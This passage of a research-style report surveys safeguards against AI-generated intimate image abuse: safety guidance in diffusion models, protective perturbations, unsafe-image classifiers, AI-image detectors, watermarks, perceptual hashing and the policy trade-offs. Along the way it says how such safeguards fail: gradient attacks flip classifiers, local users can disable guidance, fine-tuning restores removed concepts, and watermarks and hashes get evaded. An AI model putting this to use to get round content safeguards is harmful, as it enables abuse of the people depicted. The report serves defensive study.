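where η is the guidance strength. For a harmless prompt, Pan and colleagues train f(c) to have the same effect as a blank, so guidance works as usual. For a harmful one, they train it so that ε(f(c)) equals 2ε(c) − ε(blank). The bracket then becomes −[ε(c) − ε(blank)], and guidance pushes away from the prompt.

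Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 with a blank and 0.5 with the prompt, and η is 2. Ordinary guidance gives 0.5 + 2 · 0.3 = 1.1. If the network treats the prompt as harmful, its replacement for the blank gives 0.8, and the result is 0.5 − 2 · 0.3 = −0.1. This is below the blank prediction of 0.2, so guidance has moved the prediction away from the request.

When Pan and colleagues raised the guidance strength η from 0 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary guidance increased nudity from 11 to 61 per cent, while SafeCFG reduced it from 11 to 4. At the higher setting, SafeCFG also reduced pictures flagged as violent from 45 to 14 per cent. FID on harmless captions rose from 14.2 to 14.6, a much smaller loss of image quality than with most of the concept removal methods. On the larger SDXL model, nudity fell from 41 to 1 per cent and FID rose from 14.8 to 15.3.

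These results may somewhat overstate how well the safeguard works. Pan and colleagues drew some of their training prompts from the same public collection they used for testing, so the network was trained on requests similar to those in the test. The collection also consists of prompts that people wrote for ordinary use of Stable Diffusion, which are an easier test than prompts meant to defeat a safeguard.

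### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

Na and colleagues adjust the numerical form of the prompt while the picture is forming. At a denoising step, the program estimates the finished picture, gives it a safety score g, and moves the prompt c a small distance ρ along the score's gradient:

c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g

The generator then uses the adjusted prompt for its next prediction. Na and colleagues proved that, for small adjustments, this amounts to adding a guidance term to the picture's gradient. The term favours pictures that become more likely when the prompt moves in the safe direction. It therefore depends on what the generator has learned as well as on the safety score, which helps explain why the method damaged harmless pictures less than applying the score's gradient to them directly.

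On a set of 95 hostile prompts for nudity, only 8 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures were safe without guidance. The new method raised this to between 79 and 92 per cent, depending on its settings. Safe Latent Diffusion reached 76 per cent and changed the pictures more. The new method's main drawback was speed, since making four pictures took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16 seconds. Lower numerical precision cut this to between 14 and 35 seconds and kept the pictures about as safe.

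NudeNet both supplied the safety score in this test and judged the results, so the generator could have become better at passing the detector without becoming equally safe. The violence test is more convincing because CLIP provided the guidance and a separate model, GPT-4o, judged the pictures. On four newer or faster generators, the strictest setting raised the share of safe pictures from 2–12 per cent to 68–80 per cent, and FID hardly changed. This is a large improvement, but a determined user would still get a violent picture in at least one in five attempts.

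### Steering away from reference images

A reference image can also show the generator what to avoid. Kim and colleagues begin with a noisy picture that could have come from either a safe or an unsafe original. Let w be the probability that the original was safe. The generator's estimate of the finished picture is then a weighted average:

E = w · E_safe + (1 − w) · E_unsafe

Solving for the safe estimate gives

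E_safe = E + ((1 − w)/w) · (E − E_unsafe)

The program therefore moves the estimate away from the average unsafe picture, and moves it further when the original was more likely to be unsafe. The correction is one third of the difference between the two when w is 0.75, and the whole difference when w is 0.5. To approximate E_unsafe, the program averages unsafe pictures, giving more weight to those that could more easily have produced the current noisy one. It cannot calculate w exactly, so it uses a simpler approximation of the correction's strength. The correction stops before the final steps because an average of many pictures would disturb fine detail.

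In a harmless test, Kim and colleagues asked an ImageNet generator for Chihuahuas while using Chihuahua pictures as the collection to avoid. A classifier recognised the breed in 68 per cent of the pictures made without the correction and in none of those made with it. But with the correction, precision fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and recall from 0.63 to 0.58.

The method also used a collection of 515 unsafe pictures to reduce the share of hostile prompts that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 3 from 30.4 to 20.3 per cent. On an older version, it increased the time needed to make a picture from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds. But someone has to collect and store the unsafe pictures, which would usually be a crime for child sexual abuse material.

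Combining safeguards works better than using one alone. Without protection, 96 per cent of the hardest set of prompts produced nudity. A method that edits the prompt reduced this to 60 per cent, steering away from the unsafe pictures reduced it to 63 per cent, and both together reduced it to 47 per cent. If the two methods had failed independently, the combined figure would have been about 40 per cent, so they seem to miss some of the same cases.

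All of these methods depend on whoever runs the generator. A provider could include safety guidance in every request, and it would work against any harmful direction that a prompt or photograph introduced. On a personal computer, a skilled enough user might turn it off, as Carvajal Reyes and colleagues acknowledge of their own method.

### Hosted services and open weights

Withholding the generator's weights prevents customers from intervening between denoising steps, so it blocks steering with a classifier and reference images more directly than any filter. Withholding a safety classifier's weights also helps, because it makes the classifier's gradient much harder to obtain. Customers can still learn something about the gradient from the classifier's scores, but a provider can limit how many scores it gives out.

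The difference between a hosted generator and an open-weight one affects each safeguard in a different way.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and concept removal | The provider chooses the version that customers use | They come with the weights, but fine-tuning can restore what is missing |
| Prompt and upload checks | The provider can run them on every request | The user decides whether to run them |
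| Safety guidance | The provider sets its strength | The user can leave it out |
| Withheld gradients and weights | Customers receive only the finished picture | No longer possible once the weights are public |

A provider that hosts an image generator has the means to prevent abuse but may not use them. X controlled every step of the Grok feature, yet independent audits cited in *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the requests there to edit pictures of people were attempts to undress them. A website can also host an open-weight model without its protections. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports that one image site was apparently running Stable Diffusion without its standard check on finished pictures.

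A provider can fix a hosted service for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it, so any protection in the weights has to be good enough on the day of release.

Protection built into a generator's weights would be harder to remove, but it currently reduces image quality more than protection applied during generation. Pan and colleagues tried both on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fine-tuning the generator with SafeCFG's signal reduced nudity from 61 to 9 per cent but worsened FID from 14.2 to 19.2. Using SafeCFG during generation, with the weights unchanged, reduced nudity to 4 per cent with an FID of 14.6.

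Open weights have benefits, including for safety. Nearly all the experiments described here needed them, because outside researchers cannot change a closed service's denoising steps.

### Protecting the photograph

If an abuser runs an unprotected generator at home, the only remaining safeguard is one already built into the photograph. A protective perturbation is a faint pattern that someone adds to a picture before posting it, so that later attempts to edit the picture fail. It works like an adversarial example, but it targets an image editor instead of a classifier.

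The methods disrupt different parts of the editor. PhotoGuard makes the editor's compressed version of the photograph resemble something else. DiffusionGuard increases the error in the first noise prediction, which spreads through the later steps. AdvPaint interferes with the layers that relate parts of the picture to one another and to the prompt. DiffVax trains a separate network to produce the protective pattern in a single pass, instead of running a long calculation for each photograph.

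Developers had mostly tested such protections on harmless edits, such as placing a dog at a gaming convention. These edits usually keep the main subject and replace the background. Nudification edits a photograph so that a clothed person appears naked. It keeps the face and surroundings and replaces the body. Qiwei and colleagues built BODYBENCH to test the four methods against such edits. They used 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults, because testing on photographs of real people could have harmed them. Each picture had 11 masks marking different regions that someone might edit.

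The main score combines a body-part detector with a measure of exposed skin. It is 1 when neither finds anything and 0 when both give their highest result. The table compares two cases, one where the edited region exactly matches the region the defender expected and one where it differs slightly.

| Protection | Exact match | Small mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
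| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |

Only AdvPaint gave strong protection, and only when the edited region exactly matched the protected one. Its score fell to 0.46 and then 0.28 as the mismatch grew. A defender cannot know in advance which region someone will edit, and Qiwei and colleagues note that ordinary editing software creates such mismatches by default. Even with an exact match, DiffVax added clearly visible noise, which few people would want on a photograph they post.

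Even without protection, the score was 0.49 with an exact match, so the edits often failed anyway. On this measure, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection. Without the unprotected pictures for comparison, evaluators could easily have mistaken some of those failures for successful protection.

The protections also reduced the results' similarity to the original person as measured by a face-recognition network, which the main score leaves out. Similarity was about 0.60 without protection and about 0.10 with PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard or AdvPaint fitted to the body region. If people also found the person harder to recognise, the protection could reduce the harm even when it failed to prevent nudity. But faint patterns can lower a network's similarity score without making the person harder for a friend or classmate to recognise, and BODYBENCH did not test human recognition.

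The usual measures of success were nearly useless for judging these safeguards. Many earlier studies compared the edited versions of a protected and an unprotected photograph, and treated a large difference as a sign that the protection worked. But two pictures can differ greatly in colour and background while both show the person naked. Two standard measures of pixel and structural similarity correlated only weakly with the BODYBENCH score (−0.16 and −0.18).

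All the tests used an editing version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model these protections were originally built and evaluated for. Newer editors work differently, so a pattern fitted to the old one may well protect less against them. It is also uncertain how well the patterns protect against generators guided by classifiers and reference images, which BODYBENCH did not include. A pattern has to be added before a photograph is published, because adding it later does not protect copies that other people have already saved.

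## Can such abuse be detected?

Detecting abuse can mean establishing that a picture is unsafe, that AI made it, that it was made from a particular photograph, or that someone is using an account abusively. Each needs its own evidence. Knowing whether AI made a picture does not settle whether it is unsafe, since most AI-generated pictures are harmless and even a hand-drawn cartoon can be hateful. An edited portrait may look like an ordinary photograph to anyone who has not seen the original. Proving intimate image abuse usually takes several kinds of evidence.

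### Is the picture unsafe?

Many safety classifiers build on a network that already represents pictures well. Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Inferring Offensiveness in Images from Natural Language Supervision*, used CLIP with 1,674 photographs that people had rated as clearly moral or immoral. They kept CLIP fixed and learned two lists of numbers in the format it uses for captions, one for moral pictures and one for immoral ones. The classifier compares a new picture's features with both lists and chooses the closer one. It classified 96.3 per cent of held-out photographs correctly, while a network pre-trained on ImageNet reached 85 per cent at best. The test left out more than 1,200 photographs with middling ratings, which a moderator would find the hardest to judge. Q16, a widely used safety classifier, works in the same way.

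*UnsafeBench* tested Q16 and seven other classifiers on more varied material. The researchers searched a collection of web pictures and a gallery of AI-generated ones for 158 words and phrases related to 11 categories of unsafe content. Three of them labelled the 12,932 results. After they dropped the unclear pictures, 10,146 remained, about 40 per cent of them unsafe. The labellers' agreement was 0.697, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they disagreed about a fair number of pictures.

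The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flagged pictures that were unsafe and R is the share of unsafe pictures that were flagged. The table gives the scores for Q16 and two vision-language models, the freely available LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

| Category | Q16 | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Not covered | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Shocking | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
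| Violence | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Harassment | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Hate | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Hateful pictures were among the hardest for the classifiers to identify. Q16 missed 31 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of safe pictures, while GPT-4V missed only 14 per cent but wrongly flagged 43 per cent. Both missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, some of which contained neo-Nazi or antisemitic symbols. GPT-4V was also expensive and slow, costing about $20 and taking about 50 minutes per 1,000 pictures.

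Some detectors scored higher on real pictures and others on AI-generated ones. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion scored 0.83 on real sexual pictures and 0.73 on generated ones. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on generated pictures, scored 0.49 on real pictures and 0.73 on generated ones across the categories it covers. GPT-4V averaged 0.71 on both. Training data probably explains much of this, but the real and generated pictures also showed different scenes, which may account for some of the gap.

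The robustness test allowed changes of at most 1 per cent of the brightness range. Random changes of that size affected almost none of the conventional classifiers' decisions, but changes computed from each classifier's gradient, with projected gradient descent, overturned at least 99.7 per cent of their correct decisions. LLaVA kept 71 per cent of its correct decisions on real pictures and 59 per cent on generated ones. Such an attack is much harder without the classifier's weights, which is another reason for a platform to keep them private.

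The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA on most of their labelled pictures to create PerspectiveVision, which kept 93 per cent of its correct decisions under the same attack. On generated pictures from two collections, it scored 0.79, against 0.67 for GPT-4V. It had an advantage because one collection was a held-out part of the source of its training data.

### Have newer safety classifiers solved the problem?

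*SingGuard* (2026) introduces a family of safety classifiers and compares them with older and newer classifiers on the same public collections. The results for six of the models are again F1 scores.

| Model | *UnsafeBench* | Hateful memes |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SingGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
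| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The best specialised classifiers have clearly improved. GPT-5.1 has the highest score on hateful memes but one of the lower ones on the broader collection, which is hard to explain by poor image recognition. It may define "unsafe" differently from the broader collection, which includes some political, health-related and spam pictures in that category. Instructions also affect scores. In the earlier tests, GPT-4V's overall score rose from 0.61 to 0.71 when the prompt defined the unsafe categories and told the model not to use its own definition.

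*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) examined this problem with pairs of closely matched pictures, one safe and one unsafe, under several policies. Existing vision-language models had overfitted to the policies in their training and adapted badly to new ones. SingGuard's developers therefore trained it on the same content under changing rules. The model receives the current policy along with the picture and, in uncertain cases, checks the rules one by one before deciding. This would suit a medical site and a children's site that need different rules for the same photograph of a wound.

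Published scores also depend on how the test is run. *KidsNanny* (2026) measured an F1 of 76.7 per cent for Google's ShieldGemma 2 on sexual content from UnsafeBench, while Google's own paper gives 64.2. A different threshold, prompt or selection of pictures could explain the gap. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures, and three automatic checkers agreed with them on 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 per cent. A study's count of unsafe pictures could therefore depend heavily on which checker it used.

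### Did AI make it?

A provenance mark is the most direct evidence that AI made or edited a picture. Signed metadata, such as the Content Credentials defined by the industry standard C2PA, records in the file which tool did what. The tool signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the record or the picture since. The record is stored separately from the pixels, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips the metadata from uploads.

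A watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the image's pixels. As a simplified example, suppose a generator raises or lowers each of the 49,152 numbers in a small colour picture by one brightness level out of 255, following a secret pattern of pluses and minuses. The detector takes each number's difference from the average, flips its sign wherever the pattern has a minus, and adds up the results. If the numbers typically differ from the average by 50 levels, an unmarked picture gives a total of around 11,000, positive or negative, because most of the differences cancel. The watermark adds 49,152 to the total, an amount that an unmarked picture would reach by chance about once in 200,000 times. Adversarial examples also rely on many tiny changes adding up to a large total. Working watermarks use more elaborate patterns that are meant to survive resizing and cropping.

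A mark shows that someone used AI but is no evidence of abuse, since using AI to brighten a family photograph may add the same mark. A missing mark shows even less, because someone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the mark out, even where the law requires developers to include one. People have also removed watermarks from finished pictures, and *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether the removal leaves detectable traces.

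Forensic detectors work without the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) explains that every way of synthesising a picture leaves traces that differ from those of a digital camera. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a small detector that makes such traces easier to measure. It subtracts a blurred copy of the picture to isolate fine texture, shrinks the picture and enlarges it again to find which details are lost, and compares the colour channels. A second branch breaks the picture into waves of different widths and directions and measures their strength and regularity. A network then combines these measurements into one probability.

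They also collected 253,200 pictures, half of them real and half from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and used 12,660 for training and the rest for testing. To keep detectors from relying on file formats, they saved every picture as a JPEG and removed the metadata. Fifteen published detectors, used as released, got between 39 and 55 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Three of them missed at least 99.8 per cent of the generated pictures. Retraining them on the training pictures helped a lot, raising one detector from 50 to 87 per cent. The new detector reached 88.5 per cent, but it scored 70 and 68 per cent on two other collections, and on one of those it flagged 47 per cent of the real pictures as generated.

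*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its detector, FOX, had an average AUC of 93.4 on 14 generators released after December 2024. AUC measures how often a detector gives a randomly chosen generated picture a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 50 would be chance. Even with a high AUC, a platform still has to choose the score above which it flags a picture, and a threshold that suits one set of pictures may flag far too many real ones in another.

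Detection is difficult partly because the traces of generation vary. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) found that detectors built on CLIP rely on a changing mixture of photographic and perceptual cues. Ordinary handling also damages the traces. According to *Déjà VAE* (2026), resizing a picture once and saving it again as a JPEG lowers trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. The paper warns that a false accusation can harm a real person. This could happen to a photographer whose genuine picture of an assault is labelled "AI-generated".

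### What happens with pictures that people actually share?

For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, mostly in connection with public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. A reviewer checked the evidence that each AI picture was generated or edited with AI, such as a creator's admission or a published investigation. The researchers ran 24 detectors on the images and scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on AI pictures and its accuracy on real photographs.

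Ten conventional detectors averaged 58 per cent, six vision-language models specialised in forensics averaged 60 per cent, and eight general-purpose ones averaged 73 per cent. One conventional detector had averaged 95 per cent on eight older collections but scored 61 per cent on this one. The best model overall, Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected 60 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the photographs.

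The general-purpose models succeeded partly by using information outside the scene itself. One recognised a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly from the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. Captions and visible watermarks also helped. When cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, the models' detection rate fell by 45 percentage points. Their lead over conventional detectors would probably shrink in cases of intimate image abuse, because there is no press coverage of a private person's life to compare with a fabricated picture.

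Small edits were especially hard to detect. The researchers had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs, most detectors classified both versions as real. One edit removed two vehicles parked in front of a shop to suggest that someone had cleared a fire hazard, and no detector correctly distinguished the two versions. Images made by methods that keep most of a reference photograph intact may be similarly hard to detect, although Yu and colleagues did not test these methods specifically.

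### Does it come from a known picture?

Anyone with the original photograph can easily see that the vehicles are missing. Platforms can't compare every upload with every photograph pixel by pixel, so they use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) lists Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Facebook's PDQ among the services that use them. Apple developed its own perceptual hash, NeuralHash, to detect child sexual abuse material.

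*MONET* (2026), a large collection of pictures for training image generators, used a simple hash to remove duplicates. The hash converts each picture to shades of grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of waves. It keeps the 64 numbers for the broadest waves and replaces each with 1 if it is above their median and 0 if it is not, which gives a 64-digit code. The distance between two pictures is the number of digits that differ between their codes. Matches at a distance of 2 were copies that looked identical, while those at 4 included versions with slightly different resolution or colour. Larger distances began to bring in unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

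When the list is long, the choice of threshold greatly affects how many uploads match by chance. If hashes were random, two of them would fall within a distance of 4 about once in 27 trillion comparisons, and within a distance of 10 about once in 100 million. A platform with a million hashes on its list would then find a chance match for about one upload in 27 million at a threshold of 4, and one in 100 at a threshold of 10. Chance matches would be more common than this with real pictures, because they share layouts such as a horizon or a centred face.

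A strict threshold, on the other hand, misses copies that someone has cropped or flipped. *MONET* therefore added a second pass with a learned network. However, people can deliberately alter a picture so that a learned hash misses a match or produces a false one. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a defence that needs no retraining and tests it on eight learned hashes. It also discusses certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. This guarantee covers only small changes to pixel values, so it does not ensure that the hash will recognise every altered copy.

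Hash matching works best against the repeated sharing of a known picture. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, lets adults compute a hash of an intimate picture on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms. The hash of a newly generated picture won't be on any list. If the picture closely follows a reference photograph, it may still match that photograph's hash, but so will every harmless copy of the photograph. A match combined with a warning from a safety classifier would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

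Face matching can find new pictures of a person even when the pose and background have changed. A network is trained to turn each face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Matching requires a stored record of the person's face, which many people would reasonably refuse to give a platform. It also finds welcome pictures as readily as abusive ones. Protective perturbations could interfere with matching too, since several of those tested in BODYBENCH sharply reduced a face-recognition network's similarity scores.

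### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a platform receives a million pictures, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the abusive pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That gives 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7 per cent of the flagged pictures are abusive. Most flags are wrong, even though the detector is good, because harmless pictures outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1.

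This problem is hard to see in test collections because so many of their pictures are unsafe. At the error rates it had for hateful pictures in *UnsafeBench*, Q16 would correctly flag 694 of 1,000 hateful pictures in a million uploads and wrongly flag about 166,000 others. It would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary uploads, because the researchers found even the safe pictures in *UnsafeBench* by searching for unsafe subjects.

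A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it passes 90 per cent of the true alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones, 855 true and about 100 false alarms remain, so about 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. But the platform now misses 145 abusive pictures instead of 50. The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, as the table shows.

| False alarms that also pass the second check | True alarms left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right |
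|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 855 | 999 | 46% |
| 30% | 855 | 2,997 | 22% |

A second classifier that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of ordinary pictures might still flag a large share of those the first one wrongly flagged. For example, both could mistake skin-coloured sand dunes for nudity. Classifiers are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share components, and four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* used CLIP's features.

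The study by Yu and colleagues allows a rough check of whether detectors of AI-generated pictures make errors independently. In that study, 37 per cent of the AI pictures were missed by at least three quarters of the 24 detectors. Gemini caught 48 per cent of the 94 AI pictures that all ten conventional detectors missed, compared with 60 per cent of AI pictures overall. Kimi K3, another general-purpose model, caught 34 per cent of the 94, compared with 57 per cent overall. Pictures that are hard for one kind of detector therefore tend to be hard for others. Some pairs of detectors are closer to independent. For example, the conventional detector B-Free caught 33 per cent of the pictures that Gemini missed, close to its overall 36 per cent. These figures concern missed pictures, whereas the base-rate example depends on shared false alarms, for which there is less evidence.

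Human reviewers are a more independent check than a second classifier, but they are slow and also make mistakes. In the example, they would have to look at 10,940 flagged pictures per million. People create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, which would produce about 44 million flags at the same rates. At ten seconds per flag, reviewing them would take about 3,000 people working full time. The work can also harm reviewers. The labellers for *UnsafeBench* had exposure limits, scheduled breaks and regular mental health check-ins.

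### What an account's behaviour adds

A company that hosts an image generator can examine a user's activity as well as individual images. It can notice when someone repeatedly rewords a refused request, uploads photographs of the same person with the same kind of instruction, or returns under a new name after a ban. It can also catch a harmful picture story made of panels that look harmless individually.

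Counting flags over many requests partly overcomes the base-rate problem. Suppose the detector flags 1 per cent of an ordinary user's requests and 30 per cent of an abuser's, and the company reviews any account with at least four flags in 20 requests. If the flags are independent, this rule selects 89 per cent of abusers' accounts but only about one ordinary account in 23,000. If 1,000 of a million accounts belonged to abusers, the rule would select 893 of those and 43 others, so about 95 per cent of the selected accounts would belong to abusers.

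The assumption that false alarms are independent is again weak. A medical illustrator or a painter of nudes may trigger the same false alarm every day, so the rule would single out these users. A person should therefore review the account's history before the company closes it, and users need a way to appeal. Monitoring also requires keeping records of what people ask for, which intrudes on every user's privacy. An abuser who makes a single picture of one victim may never reach the threshold.

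### Does classifier guidance leave a trace?

No published study seems to have tested whether a detector can recognise pictures made with classifier guidance, but there is some reason to expect that the guidance leaves a trace. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that classifier guidance can be seen as a gradient-based attack on a classifier. The guiding classifier might therefore be unusually confident about the finished picture compared with other classifiers of similar accuracy, especially at a high guidance scale.

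Other choices made during generation do leave traces. In *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024) trained a network to tell which of 12 generators had made a picture, or whether it was real. It was right 91 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for guessing. They then kept the generator fixed and varied one setting at a time. A network could identify which of ten random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise, had produced a picture at least 98.8 per cent of the time. It identified the sampling method, the rule for moving from one denoising step to the next, only 20 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues did not test guidance.

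The closest evidence concerns classifier-free guidance and suggests that it makes little difference to detection. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) includes results for four detectors from 2020 on pictures from one generator, made with and without such guidance. Each detector's two scores differ by at most one percentage point. The detectors were designed to detect AI-generated pictures in general, so they could have missed a trace that a specialised detector would find.

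A trace of classifier guidance could also be faint, because the generator seems to remove much of the noise in a classifier's gradient. A robust classifier's gradient contains recognisable features, which would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary picture content. To test a detector properly, researchers would need to make harmless pictures with and without guidance, using the same generator, labels and starting noise. They should resize and re-save the pictures before running the detector, and use guiding classifiers that were not part of its training. Even a reliable detector would only show how someone made a picture, not whether they meant to cause harm, because researchers who use guidance to turn lynxes into cheetahs would leave the same trace as an abuser.

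### What happens on a private computer

When someone runs an open-weight model at home, its developer doesn't see the prompt, the reference image, the choice of classifier, the number of failed attempts or the finished picture. Nothing reaches a company's systems until the person uploads or sends something.

| Evidence | Company that hosts a generator | Platform where someone shares the picture |
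|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reference image and refused attempts | Available | Usually unavailable |
| Finished picture | Available in its original form | Available, though often resized or cropped |
| Provenance mark | The company can add one | Available only if someone added it and it survived |
| Match with a known picture or face | Possible with a suitable list | Possible with a suitable list |
| Account behaviour | Requests and uploads | Posts, messages and reports from other users |

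When someone makes a picture at home, the platform where it is posted has the first realistic chance to detect it. The platform can run a safety classifier on each upload, compare the upload's hash with those of known abusive pictures, and check whether the account keeps targeting the same person. It doesn't need to know whether the picture came from classifier guidance, fine-tuning or an ordinary editing program.

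This kind of detection happens only after the picture exists, and perhaps after other people have seen it. Some pictures never reach a platform that can check them. On an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read the picture, so the company's servers cannot scan it. A picture that stays on one computer may go undetected unless someone finds it there or the police search the device.

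Reports from victims and witnesses fill part of this gap, and they can reveal that the person did not agree, which no detector can do. Once a reviewer confirms a report, the platform can add the picture's hash to its list and automatically block most further copies.

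## Why look for such abuse, and what does the law require?

Detection comes only after a picture exists, and it produces many false alarms. There are still reasons to do it, though each meets a serious objection. Safeguards let some abusive pictures through, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Many victims don't know that a picture of them exists, and finding it gives them evidence. Fear of discovery may also deter some people from making such pictures.

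### Should companies check what people make in private?

No published safeguard stops every offensive picture, but a second check, on the finished picture or when someone posts it, can catch some of those that get through.

To find the abusive pictures, however, a company also has to examine the harmless ones, which are the great majority. People use image generators for things they would rather keep private, such as an erotic drawing of an invented character or a picture of an illness they have told nobody about. If they know that software inspects every request, they may avoid legal subjects.

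For a hosted generator, this objection is weaker than it looks, because the company's computers have to process the prompt and any uploaded photograph anyway. An automatic check reveals little more unless the company stores the result or shows it to staff, so the loss of privacy depends mostly on how long the company keeps records and who can see them. Checking public posts intrudes even less, because the user has already chosen to show the picture to strangers.

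The objection is much stronger for a private computer, where detection would mean scanning people's own files. Even a picture that never leaves someone's computer can do harm, because they can threaten to post it. Euronews (2026) cites a study which found that threats to post sexually explicit material without consent raise the odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm. Still, scanning everyone's devices would expose a vast number of harmless files to find a few abusive ones, and the arguments for detection don't seem strong enough to justify that.

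### Will abusers just go elsewhere?

When someone makes an abusive picture at home with an open-weight model, it can usually be detected only once they share it. Abusers can share pictures on sites that don't check for them, and a site that attracts visitors with abusive pictures has no reason to run a detector. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Targeted and Ignored* that most of the harm from AI-generated intimate images occurs on small websites, often offshore, while the EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

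These sites still depend on larger companies for visitors and money. Shultz and colleagues therefore want search engines to drop every result for a domain that authorities have seized. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to have a duty to check for this kind of business. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or colleague has to reach people who know the victim, and most of those people use ordinary platforms.

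Detection on mainstream services can therefore limit the harm even if some abusers leave. It does very little about closed forums and encrypted chats, so that part of the objection stands, but this is more a reason to expect less from detection than to give it up.

### Who looks for pictures that victims haven't found?

EU rules currently depend on victims finding the images and reporting them, which Shultz and colleagues consider one of the main reasons the rules fail. To estimate how many politicians are affected, they searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked pictures of celebrities or candid pictures of women in public life. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

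The figure includes members who were only "associated with" deepfake pornography. Eight members, all women (about 3 per cent of the women), appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The researchers also found "gateway" pages for 22 members. These pages put a link to a nudification tool next to a politician's biography or portrait. More than eight members may be victims, because a search by name misses any picture posted without the name.

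Searches of public websites also miss some kinds of victim. Euronews reports that 99 per cent of deepfake victims are women and girls, but in the RMIT survey, men reported AI-generated image abuse more often than women. The survey also counted threats, which a blackmailer may never carry out.

If platforms search on victims' behalf, they will also find art, satire and research. A detector that looks for nudity and a known politician's face could flag a satirical painting of a naked president as readily as a deepfake. Companies usually risk more by leaving up an abusive picture than by deleting a lawful one, so they have a reason to delete when in doubt.

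A platform could reduce this problem by notifying the person shown instead of deleting the picture at once. People could choose to register their faces and then say whether they had agreed to a picture. But the platform would have to store biometric data, and a politician could use the notices to suppress satire unless a reviewer checked each complaint. The objection remains strong for paintings, cartoons and memes, where someone has to judge what the picture means, but it is weak for copies of a picture that a reviewer has already confirmed as abusive.

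### Evidence, deterrence and false accusations

Detection can allow a platform to save a picture, the account name and the time of posting before the user deletes them. A company that hosts a generator may also have the prompt and the original photograph, which could show that the user meant to create a nude image of a particular person. This evidence is useful to victims who want to sue and police who need to identify the maker.

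The claim about deterrence has less support. No study seems to have measured whether detection makes people less likely to create abusive images. Detection may do little to deter perpetrators who see the pictures as a joke, since they may not expect anyone to treat them as a crime. A warning when they type the request might deter them more than the prospect of an investigation months later.

The same evidence can point to the wrong person, since even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. If a platform wrongly reports someone for making sexual pictures of a colleague or a child, that person could lose their job long before an investigation clears them. Human review before any serious consequence, and a right to see the evidence and appeal, make wrongful accusations less common but cannot rule them out.

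Consent is especially hard to establish afterwards. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, one interviewee argues that whoever creates or shares the image should have to prove consent, because victims shouldn't have to prove they never gave it. This seems reasonable when a platform is deciding whether to leave a picture up, since someone who had permission can usually prove it. Such a rule would be harder to reconcile with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

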